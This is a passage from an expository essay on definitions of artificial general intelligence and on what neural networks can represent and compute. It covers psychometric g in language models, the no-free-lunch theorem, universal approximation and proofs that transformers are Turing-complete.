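| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

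The totals depend on using an ordinary average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and recalculates the scores with averages that penalise weak spots to varying degrees. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57 per cent to zero. But a system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100 per cent on any of these averages, so the choice of average affects how far from AGI a system appears to be, but not which systems pass.

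Under this definition, a short proof shows that some deep-learning systems are not generally intelligent. Suppose a network's weights stay fixed after training and the surrounding program saves nothing between conversations. If a user mentions a name on Monday and asks for it on Tuesday, the system receives the same input on Tuesday whatever the name was, so it can only guess. It therefore fails at long-term memory storage and cannot reach 100 per cent. The proof does not apply if the program can store notes, and it does not show how well the network reasons.

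In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that grades systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance, as the depth of a system's capabilities compared with people's, and generality, as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" AGI at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as a virtuoso but narrow system. The framework placed the general-purpose models of about 2024 at "Emerging", one level below Competent.

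Performance thus has several levels, but generality is only "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. For a proof, "most tasks" is the harder phrase to define, since it has no meaning until someone lists the tasks or explains how to sample them.

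In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) continue the work at Google DeepMind by proposing a testing procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They set no pass mark, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need "further scrutiny" because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

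Burnell and colleagues also note that earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own procedure counts built-in tools as part of the system. They acknowledge that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### General intelligence as a correlation between tests

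In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, g, to explain this. Statisticians estimate g by finding the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of that variation.

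In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but 58 per cent of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those models' scores.

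Part of this figure reflects progress over time, since later models do better than early ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend for each benchmark, the component still accounted for 77 per cent. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 per cent. Scores may also correlate because models have overlapping training data and because companies tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

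Krakauer found the "fall" in the paper's title by splitting the models by release date and using four benchmarks. The component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that, when companies began training models specially for reasoning. Krakauer suggests that abilities are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a single group, the figure stayed above 90 per cent.

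Krakauer also reports that removing the general component turns 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks negative, and takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the component had masked. But the component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting such an average leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero. Their correlations must therefore average about −0.25 for almost any set of models, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The way the benchmarks group is more informative: competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and arithmetic with programming.

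Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity supposed to cause it. The pattern is well established in people, but several theories explain it without a single capacity. For example, different tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

Krakauer concludes that AI models show general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". This conclusion describes a group of models, because the general factor, g, is calculated from how test scores correlate across a group. If three models scored 1, 2 and 3 per cent respectively on every test, they would have a perfect general factor and almost no ability. A single model has no general factor, so a theorem about what one network can do cannot use g to define general intelligence.

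### The no-free-lunch theorem

People's scores on different mental tasks correlate, which is known as the g factor, but intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can attempt. Chollet compares the g factor to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups also correlate, but even a very fit person would not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are almost perfect at finding short routes on a flat map, but they do much worse when asked for the longest route and can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions.

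According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a limit of this kind applies to every learner. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen cases. The smallest interesting example has three points, a, b and c, each with a label of 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label them. Suppose that a learner has seen that a is 0 and b is 1. Two of the eight labellings fit what it has seen:

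a = 0, b = 1, c = 0
a = 0, b = 1, c = 1

A learner that predicts 0 for c is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and a learner that predicts 1 does the reverse. If it predicts 1 with probability q, it is right with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, and the average is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½.

The same holds for the other three possible pairs of labels for a and b. With more points, one can match each labelling that fits the data with another that differs only at the point in question, so every learner, however capable, again averages one half on each unseen point, the same as a coin flip.

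The proof treats all labellings as equally likely, and nearly all labellings are patternless. If the inputs are strings of 20 bits, a labelling is a list of about a million 0s and 1s, and fewer than one such list in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the list. Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe don't follow the uniform distribution the theorem assumes. If the second labelling above had a probability of 0.9, for example, a learner that predicted 1 would be right 90 per cent of the time. The theorem still shows that learning requires assumptions about the data, but human learners make such assumptions too.

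### LeCun, Hassabis and the charge of incoherence

In December 2025 this theorem came up in a public argument about whether general intelligence exists, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the phrase means human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

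Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he considered an architecture general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

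LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. They argue that people can do neither, because finite memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think this holds even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious.

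Hassabis's criterion has a further problem, because a system that can run any program cannot necessarily find the right one from data. No single learning program can meet the criterion if it is taken literally, even with unlimited time and memory. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every digit wrong. A learner can meet a weaker version of the criterion, which requires it to master every sequence that programs generate within some fixed time limit, provided that the learner itself may run for much longer.

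Goldfeder and colleagues reject most published definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, meaning it gives a clear way to measure progress. They judge the Legg–Hutter definition and the Levels of AGI infeasible. They call the definitions of Chollet, Hassabis, and Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, and find the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", unassessable. Their table lists the OpenAI definition twice, and in one entry they wrongly credit it to Morris and colleagues and mark it inconsistent. They explain that a definition may fail in several ways and that they list only one failure per entry.

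Goldfeder and colleagues invoke the no-free-lunch theorem mainly to support their charge of infeasibility, but it does not support that charge against either definition. As Legg and Hutter pointed out, the theorem does not apply to a score that weights problems unequally. Nor does it apply to the Levels, which concern tasks that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow if every task needed its own equal share, but a learner could spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. One method can also serve infinitely many tasks, as the addition procedure taught in school works for every pair of numbers.

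Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the definition is inconsistent because one limited to human abilities cannot claim to be "general". The theorem supports their premise that human intelligence is not universal. But nothing could satisfy a contradictory definition, and educated adults satisfy this one, since they already have the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is a dispute about semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when naming the goal of a whole field. That may be a good reason to choose another name, but it does not show that no machine could meet the definition.

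The strongest of the three charges is that some definitions cannot be assessed, and it does not depend on the theorem. "Most economically valuable work" covers a set of tasks that keeps changing, and no one has listed them. The paper's own alternative has a similar weakness. It defines superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper proposes to measure this ability by the speed of learning, but a tester would still have to choose the tasks, and the paper does not define "useful".

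They conclude that specialised AI systems will in practice outperform general ones. They would not, for example, give one AI the jobs of predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialised part. Although LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, he does not deny that deep learning could surpass people. The paper recommends self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, as a promising route to its goal.

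### Whether generality is all or nothing

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hold that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They compare it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, because a machine with that ability differs in kind from one that falls just short. They argue that people can likewise form a model of any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper, and that limits on memory affect only how large a model people can handle. General intelligence, in their view, is a planning procedure that can use any such model to pursue any goal. They suspect that language models have a vast stock of ready-made methods but lack this procedure.

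If they are right, a proof would have an exact target, but they have not specified the planning procedure precisely enough for a theorem. Behaviour may not reveal general intelligence either. They accept that a new general intelligence could have so few resources that it would look like a system that is not generally intelligent.

Critics reply that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Some extremely simple rule systems meet it, and ordinary computers, apart from their finite memory, met it decades ago. Programmers have since combined computers with planning methods in many ways without any sudden jump to general intelligence. People can reliably follow only a few dozen steps of an unfamiliar procedure without writing anything down. A gradual change can also look like a threshold. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit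 as r approaches 1. If an ability worked like this, steady increases in r would produce small gains at first and then enormous ones.

Chollet takes the opposite view, that general intelligence is a spectrum, "not a binary property". *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives a formula for measuring generality by degree. If Q is a probability distribution over tasks and f(t) is a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, the model's generality is E[f(t)], its expected performance on a task drawn from Q. The formula requires no hidden quantity called intelligence. How learners compare depends on Q. If Q makes every possible labelling equally likely, all learners score the same, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires, but if Q reflects human work, their scores may differ greatly.

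Two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure. They plot success against difficulty and count a model as more general if its successes spread over a narrower range of difficulty. A model does well on this measure if it does all the easy tasks before it starts to fail. But a model that can do only the easiest tasks has the narrowest range, so the second measure is misleading without the first.

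### Precision, testing and ordinary usage

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing an everyday concept with an exact one. The replacement should resemble the ordinary concept, be exact, lead to new laws or measurements, and be simple. These criteria can conflict. Zoologists made the concept "fish" more useful by excluding whales, which people had long called fish. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact, simple and easy to test, but it would not be about intelligence. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Anyone proving a theorem with this definition would still need to specify which predictions count and what a benefit is.

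Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives up much more of the ordinary concept for exactness. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system as

log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit while C stays fixed. A short program for multiplication knows multiplication, since the same instructions work for numbers of any length. A circuit that adds two numbers of n digits does not know addition, however reliably it works, because longer numbers require more gates.

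The density measure separates general methods from stored answers, which neither the Legg–Hutter score nor a conversational test does. Choi estimates that a table of replies for every conversation of 100 words has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, but few people would accept that it is more intelligent than the table. A proof that a network had a high density would not persuade most people that it was generally intelligent.

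Definitions based on human tests are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but they leave more for the tester to decide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues highly for its established tests and clear comparison group, but finds that their definition leaves open whether a system that performs well only when prompted would pass. Anyone proving a theorem about a network would have to settle this, because a network may answer every question correctly and still never set itself a task.

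*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines Legg and Hutter's approach with Chollet's. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies "across any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information", and gives humans, individually and as a civilisation, as the only known example. The charge of inconsistency has more force against this definition. If "any domain" includes every computable task, the argument from the opposite-digit sequence rules out every learner that a computer could simulate. That may include people, in which case they would not be an example of general intelligence. If "any domain" means any domain that people can master, humans fit the definition, but identifying those domains requires studying people.

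## What neural networks can represent

A proof about neural networks has to start from what they can represent, whichever definition of general intelligence it uses. The best-known result, the universal approximation theorem, is about functions, which are fixed rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Later theorems are about programs, and show that networks running in a loop can carry out any computation. People cite both results as reasons to think that deep learning could in principle produce a general intelligence.

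### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for networks with one hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is a list of n input numbers, each between 0 and 1. Each of the N hidden units multiplies the inputs by its own weights w, adds the results and its own offset b, and applies a nonlinear activation function σ to the total. The output is the sum of the units' values, weighted by α. Cybenko allows σ to be any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very positive ones, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

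The theorem is that for every continuous function f of n inputs, and every error ε greater than 0, there are a number of units N and a set of weights for which

|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem guarantees that a network exists only once the function and the permitted error have been chosen, and it sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar result for any σ that rises from 0 to 1, even in jumps, and for any closed and bounded region of inputs. They also proved that a network can approximate discontinuous functions, such as yes-or-no decisions, to within any chosen error, except on a set of inputs whose total probability can be made as small as one likes.

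They were responding to a 1969 result by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had shown that networks without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions. The usual example of a function they can't represent is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit gives 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0. To be right on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. To be right on (0, 0), it needs b < 0. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is positive, and the unit wrongly gives 1 on (1, 1). A hidden layer removes this limit and every other limit of the same kind.

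*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that a network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator if and only if σ is not a polynomial, leaving aside some badly behaved choices of σ. Unlike Cybenko's version, this result covers the rule that many current networks use, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof that a polynomial σ fails is short. If σ(z) is z², for example, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. Any sum of such units is also a polynomial of degree at most 2, so the network cannot closely match a curve with several bends, however many units it has.

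### Building a function out of bumps

Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function no network can approximate and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't show how to choose the weights. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds the network step by step.

Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and the logistic σ. A unit with weight 1,000 and offset −400 computes σ(1000(x − 0.4)). This is about 0.00005 when x is 0.39 and about 0.99995 when x is 0.41, so the unit is almost a switch that turns on at 0.4. A second unit can turn on at 0.6 in the same way. The difference

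h · σ(1000(x − 0.4)) − h · σ(1000(x − 0.6))

is then very close to h between 0.4 and 0.6, and very close to 0 everywhere else. Two units have made a bump of height h.

A network can approximate a function by placing bumps side by side. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, it can use ten bumps, each 0.1 wide and as high as the value of f at its midpoint. (The outermost steps should lie slightly beyond 0 and 1.) Between 0.4 and 0.5 the network outputs 0.45², or 0.2025, while the true value runs from 0.16 to 0.25, so the error is less than 0.05. The largest error, close to x = 1, is just under 0.1. A hundred narrower bumps with steeper sides reduce it to about 0.01. The method works for every continuous function on the interval, because a continuous function changes very little over a short enough stretch.

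With two inputs, the bumps for each input form ridges across a square. The sum of two ridges, one for each input, is 2 where they cross and at most 1 elsewhere. A unit in a second hidden layer with a threshold of 1.5 therefore switches on only in the small square where they cross. With ten inputs, the sum is 10 inside one small cell and at most 9 outside it. This construction needs one more hidden layer than Cybenko's theorem does, but it shows where the network's representational power comes from.

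The number of bumps grows quickly with the number of inputs, because each cell needs its own bump. At a spacing of 0.1, one input needs 10 bumps, two inputs need 100, and ten inputs need ten billion. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need 10⁷⁸⁴ bumps.

For most functions, no cleverer construction would avoid this growth. McAllester's lecture slides, *Architectures and Universality* (2017), give a counting argument. It uses only the corners of the region, where every input is either 0 or 1. With m inputs there are 2^m corners, and a continuous function can have any value at each corner, whatever its values at the others. Describing the function therefore takes at least 2^m bits, and the weights have to contain them. With 100 inputs, that is about 10³⁰ bits. One of the slides is titled "The Cybenko Theorem is Irrelevant". Cybenko himself had suspected that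 the great majority of problems would "require astronomical numbers of terms".

The counting argument applies to typical functions, though, and a typical function has no pattern, like most of the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem. A function with enough structure may need only a small network, especially a deep one. McAllester cites work by Matus Telgarsky that gives conditions under which shallow networks need exponentially more weights than deeper ones. The universal approximation theorem applies equally to all continuous functions, so it cannot show whether a small network could represent intelligent behaviour.

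### Why universality is not evidence of intelligence

Anyone who builds a network out of bumps must already know the function f, because the height of each bump is the value of f at that point. The network can hold a wise person's replies to every message, like Aaronson's table of conversations, but only if somebody has supplied them. Training has to work from a limited set of examples. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning", and Hornik and colleagues list inadequate learning and too few units among the reasons a network might fail in practice. The theorem also covers only a bounded region of inputs.

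A calculation in Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* shows that a network can represent the correct label for every image in a collection without having learned to label new ones. A standard collection of handwritten digits contains 70,000 images of 784 pixels each. By Hutter's count, a network with only 360 hidden units can label all of them correctly, though the pixels may first need tiny random changes to remove coincidences. For 14 million photographs with 21,000 labels, 1,080 units are enough. The construction groups the images and encloses each group in an extremely thin slab of the space of possible images. A new image would almost certainly fall outside all the slabs, so the network would give it a default label regardless of what it showed.

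Other families of functions are universal in the same sense. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that for every continuous function on an interval and every ε greater than 0, some polynomial stays within ε of the function. This is consistent with the result of Leshno and colleagues, because adding units to a network whose σ is a polynomial does not raise the degree of its output, whereas Weierstrass's theorem allows polynomials of any degree. Sums of sines and cosines are also universal, as are lookup tables that round each input to the nearest grid point and return a stored value. The textbook chapter describes the bump network as essentially a lookup table.

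Large networks would be universal approximators whether or not training could ever make one intelligent, so their universality is not evidence either way. The universal approximation theorem does refute the objection that networks with hidden layers cannot be intelligent because the functions they can represent are too restricted.

### Simulating one step of a Turing machine

Each function in the theorem has a fixed number of inputs. A program can accept an input of any length, and the input can determine how long the program runs. To do the same, a network needs a loop and some way of storing intermediate results.

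At each step, a Turing machine's table of rules maps the current state and the symbol under the machine's head to a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. A small network can hold this table because it has finitely many possible inputs. The endless tape is harder to represent, and the published constructions differ mainly in where they store it.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, using a number of steps proportional to the machine's own. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal machine. The network can store the machine's tape in the digits of its units' activations.

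A standard way of doing this splits the tape at the head into two stacks, one for each side, so that moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. A stack of 0s and 1s becomes a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, for example, is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. If the fraction is at least 3/4, the top symbol is 1, and if it is below 1/2, the top symbol is 0. To remove the top symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit:

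4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375 = 1/4 + 3/16

The result encodes the remaining stack, 0, 1. To put a symbol on top, the network divides by 4 and adds a quarter of the new digit. Units that multiply, add and clip values to between 0 and 1 can do all of this. This assumes that numbers have unlimited precision. Each symbol takes two bits, so a 64-bit number can hold at most 32.

A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier tokens, so it needs a different method. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete, using a log in place of a tape. Each new token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Attention works out where the head is by averaging all the recorded moves, and then finds the most recent token from a time when the head was on the same cell. That token contains the symbol now under the head. If the head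 is 3 cells to the right of its starting point after 1,000 steps, the average move is 0.003, and longer runs require the network to distinguish ever finer fractions. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a survey of these proofs, accordingly classify the construction as needing both unlimited precision and a context window that grows with every step. (The context window is the stretch of text that the network can take in at once.)

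More recent constructions avoid unlimited precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes a transformer that also writes one token per step, but its weights have only three possible values. The designer must set a limit on the number of steps in advance, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of that limit, so a long enough computation requires a deeper network.

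Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of weights fixed. They use the context window as a queue that contains the whole tape. Each token consists of a symbol and a state. Suppose a rule says that in state A, on reading 1, the machine writes 0 and changes to state B. The network carries it out as follows:

1. A position code marks the oldest token in the window with a 2, the newest with a 1 and all the others with 0. Attention selects the token with the highest mark and copies its symbol, here 1.
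2. The newest token supplies the current state, here A.
3. The feed-forward step has the rule table built into it, and turns the pair (A, 1) into the pair (0, B).
4. The network outputs (0, B) as the next token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

One layer is enough. A Turing machine's head can also move left, but a queue moves in only one direction, so to simulate a move to the left the network has to copy the rest of the queue to the back, one token at a time. In a later paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang say that the number of tokens per step grows in proportion to the length of the window, and they look for a method that needs fewer. For a machine that uses a million cells of tape, each step could take about a million tokens.

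The idealisation in Li and Wang's theorem is the length of the window, which has to be as long as the tape that the computation uses. The position code has to change with the window's length so that the 2 stays on the oldest token. They prove that, up to constant factors, a fixed-size transformer with a window of length s can solve exactly the same yes-or-no problems as a Turing machine with s cells of tape.

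### Putting the tape outside the network

All these networks have weights designed for the purpose. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead used Google's existing Flan-U-PaLM model without changing its 540 billion trained weights. The tape was an ordinary computer memory, and a simple program passed text between it and the model. Schuurmans restricted this program to matching and substituting patterns so that its own computing power could not account for the result.

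The system simulates a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which contains the rules for that state. In state A, the rule for reading 0 is to write 0, move right and change to state B. The program looks up the current symbol, inserts it into state A's prompt and sends the prompt to the model. If the symbol is 0, the model outputs a short line of assignments that set the cell to 0, add 1 to the head's position and select B's prompt as the next one. The program stores these values and repeats the process.

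Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state has the same rule for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts occur. Schuurmans tried all 29, with the model set to always choose its most probable token, and every reply was correct. Those 29 checks, together with an induction on the number of steps, prove that the system can run any program if the memory is unlimited. Some other models failed, however, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts with an "else" clause. A table with 29 entries could replace the language model without loss of computing power.

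Schuurmans and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, do without the separate memory and keep the text in a queue of unlimited length. At each step the network reads a few tokens at the front, the program deletes the first one, and the network's output goes to the back. If the network adds only one token for each one deleted, the queue never grows, and the system has no more memory than its input takes up. If it may add two, the queue can grow, and the system is Turing-complete.

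Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, analyse a system closer to current AI agents, in which one transformer decides what to do next, another carries it out, and simple tools read and write an external memory. They prove that for every Turing machine, some agent of this kind with fixed weights and fixed precision gives the same outputs.

| Result | Where the tape is | What must be unlimited, besides time |
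|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Digits of numbers inside the network | Precision |
| Pérez and colleagues | A log of past steps | Precision and context window |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | A log of past steps | Size of the network and context window |
| Li and Wang | A queue inside the context window | Context window |
| Schuurmans | External memory | External memory |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | A queue of text outside the window | The queue |
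| Qiao and colleagues | External memory | External memory |

### One network or a series of larger ones

No real computer has unlimited memory, so a laptop is Turing-complete only under a similar idealisation, and this is not an objection to networks in particular. But a laptop's owner can add storage without redesigning the processor, and Cui and colleagues argue that many of the proofs about transformers don't describe a system that can be extended in this way. If longer inputs require more precision or a longer window, the theorem describes a series of different networks, one for each length. Cui and colleagues consider such results useful for estimating resources, but not proof that any single deployed system is Turing-complete.

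Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even with an unlimited chain of thought. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but beyond some length a fixed network with rounded numbers cannot give each sum its own answer, because the codes for position eventually repeat and attention to distant tokens can round down to zero. This does not contradict Li and Wang, who adjust the position code for each window length, whereas Qiao and colleagues keep everything fixed.

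Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. For a common transformer design with L layers, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes the network's final output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the network. This shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. If the correct next token must always beat the others by some fixed margin, no single network of this design can do arithmetic on inputs of every length.

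They also compared three open models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. On the longest expressions, an agent that worked through one operation at a time was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one go. On short ones the agent sometimes did worse, since each extra step was another chance for error. Expressions with 30 operations are probably much too short for the theorem to matter, so the experiment is better evidence that loops help in practice than that the theorem explains why.

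According to Cui and colleagues, what a system can compute depends more on the software that manages the model's context than on the model itself. They consider a fixed network with a limited context window. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length whenever the window fills up, the system has a fixed amount of memory and cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same. If the software instead lets the network read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete. If the software can run Python code, the system is Turing-complete whatever the network does, because Python already is.

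### From "some program" to "some network"

These theorems support a short argument that a network could be generally intelligent:

1. Some program is generally intelligent.
2. For every program, there is a network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs when it runs in a loop with enough memory.
3. Therefore some network, running in a loop with enough memory, is generally intelligent.

The argument is valid if general intelligence depends only on the outputs a system gives for each input. The Legg–Hutter score meets this condition because it depends only on an agent's behaviour. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not quite meet it, because speed is one of their ten abilities. A simulation that used a million tokens for each step of the original program would give all the right answers but lose marks for being slow.

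Given the idealisations in the table, the constructions establish the second premise but not the first. The first would follow if a computer could simulate a human brain closely enough, but whether one could is a separate dispute.

Li and Wang give a version of the argument that does not assume anyone already has the intelligent program. They point out that a transformer of fixed size could run universal search, a procedure the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The search runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of length ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and checks every proposed solution. If some program solves a class of problems quickly, the search also solves them, slower only by a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem. Li and Wang conclude that a single small transformer can in principle have "a form of general reasoning ability".

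That factor is about 2^ℓ. If the shortest good program is 100 bits long, which is only about a dozen characters of text, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as the program itself. The procedure also works only on problems for which a program can check a proposed solution, such as finding a proof, so it would not help much with a task like writing a letter of condolence.

The three-step argument does not depend on any property of neural networks. It would be just as valid if "a program in C++" replaced "a network". McAllester's slides describe C++ as a "universal architecture" and include the Turing tarpit theorem, according to which "the choice of programming language does not matter". This theorem is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, with a compiler in place of the interpreter.

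The 15-state machine that Schuurmans used is also universal, so universality gives no more reason to expect general intelligence from deep learning than from that machine.

The conclusion need not be about a deep-learning system either, meaning one whose behaviour comes mainly from a trained, many-layered network. Li and Wang's transformer has a single layer with weights set by hand. Schuurmans did use a trained network, but it would only answer the same 29 prompts over and over, so if someone put an intelligent program on the tape, the intelligence would come from the program.

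The important difference between networks and C++ is how people find good programs. Changing one character of a C++ program usually breaks it, whereas a small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only a little, so gradient descent can improve a network step by step. The textbook chapter on bumps calls the combination of universality with learning algorithms "an attractive mix". But an argument based on that combination also needs evidence about which programs the algorithms find.

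The simulation theorems limit what an impossibility proof can claim. An argument that no network with a loop and an external memory could be generally intelligent, whatever its weights, would also rule out every computer program, unless it relied on something that simulation does not preserve, such as speed. A proof aimed at deep learning in particular needs a further restriction on the size of the network, on what training can find, or on whether the network can loop.

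## What transformers cannot compute, and which limits are proved

An impossibility proof about deep learning could assume that the network has limited depth and no loops. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind since the 1960s. The earliest famous ones are about a machine with a single trained layer, but many readers thought they applied to all neural networks.

### The perceptron theorems

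In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed a machine that classifies pictures of black and white points. Its fixed detectors each respond to some of the points. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a trained weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The "exclusive or" problem is the smallest case, with two points and detectors that each respond to only one.

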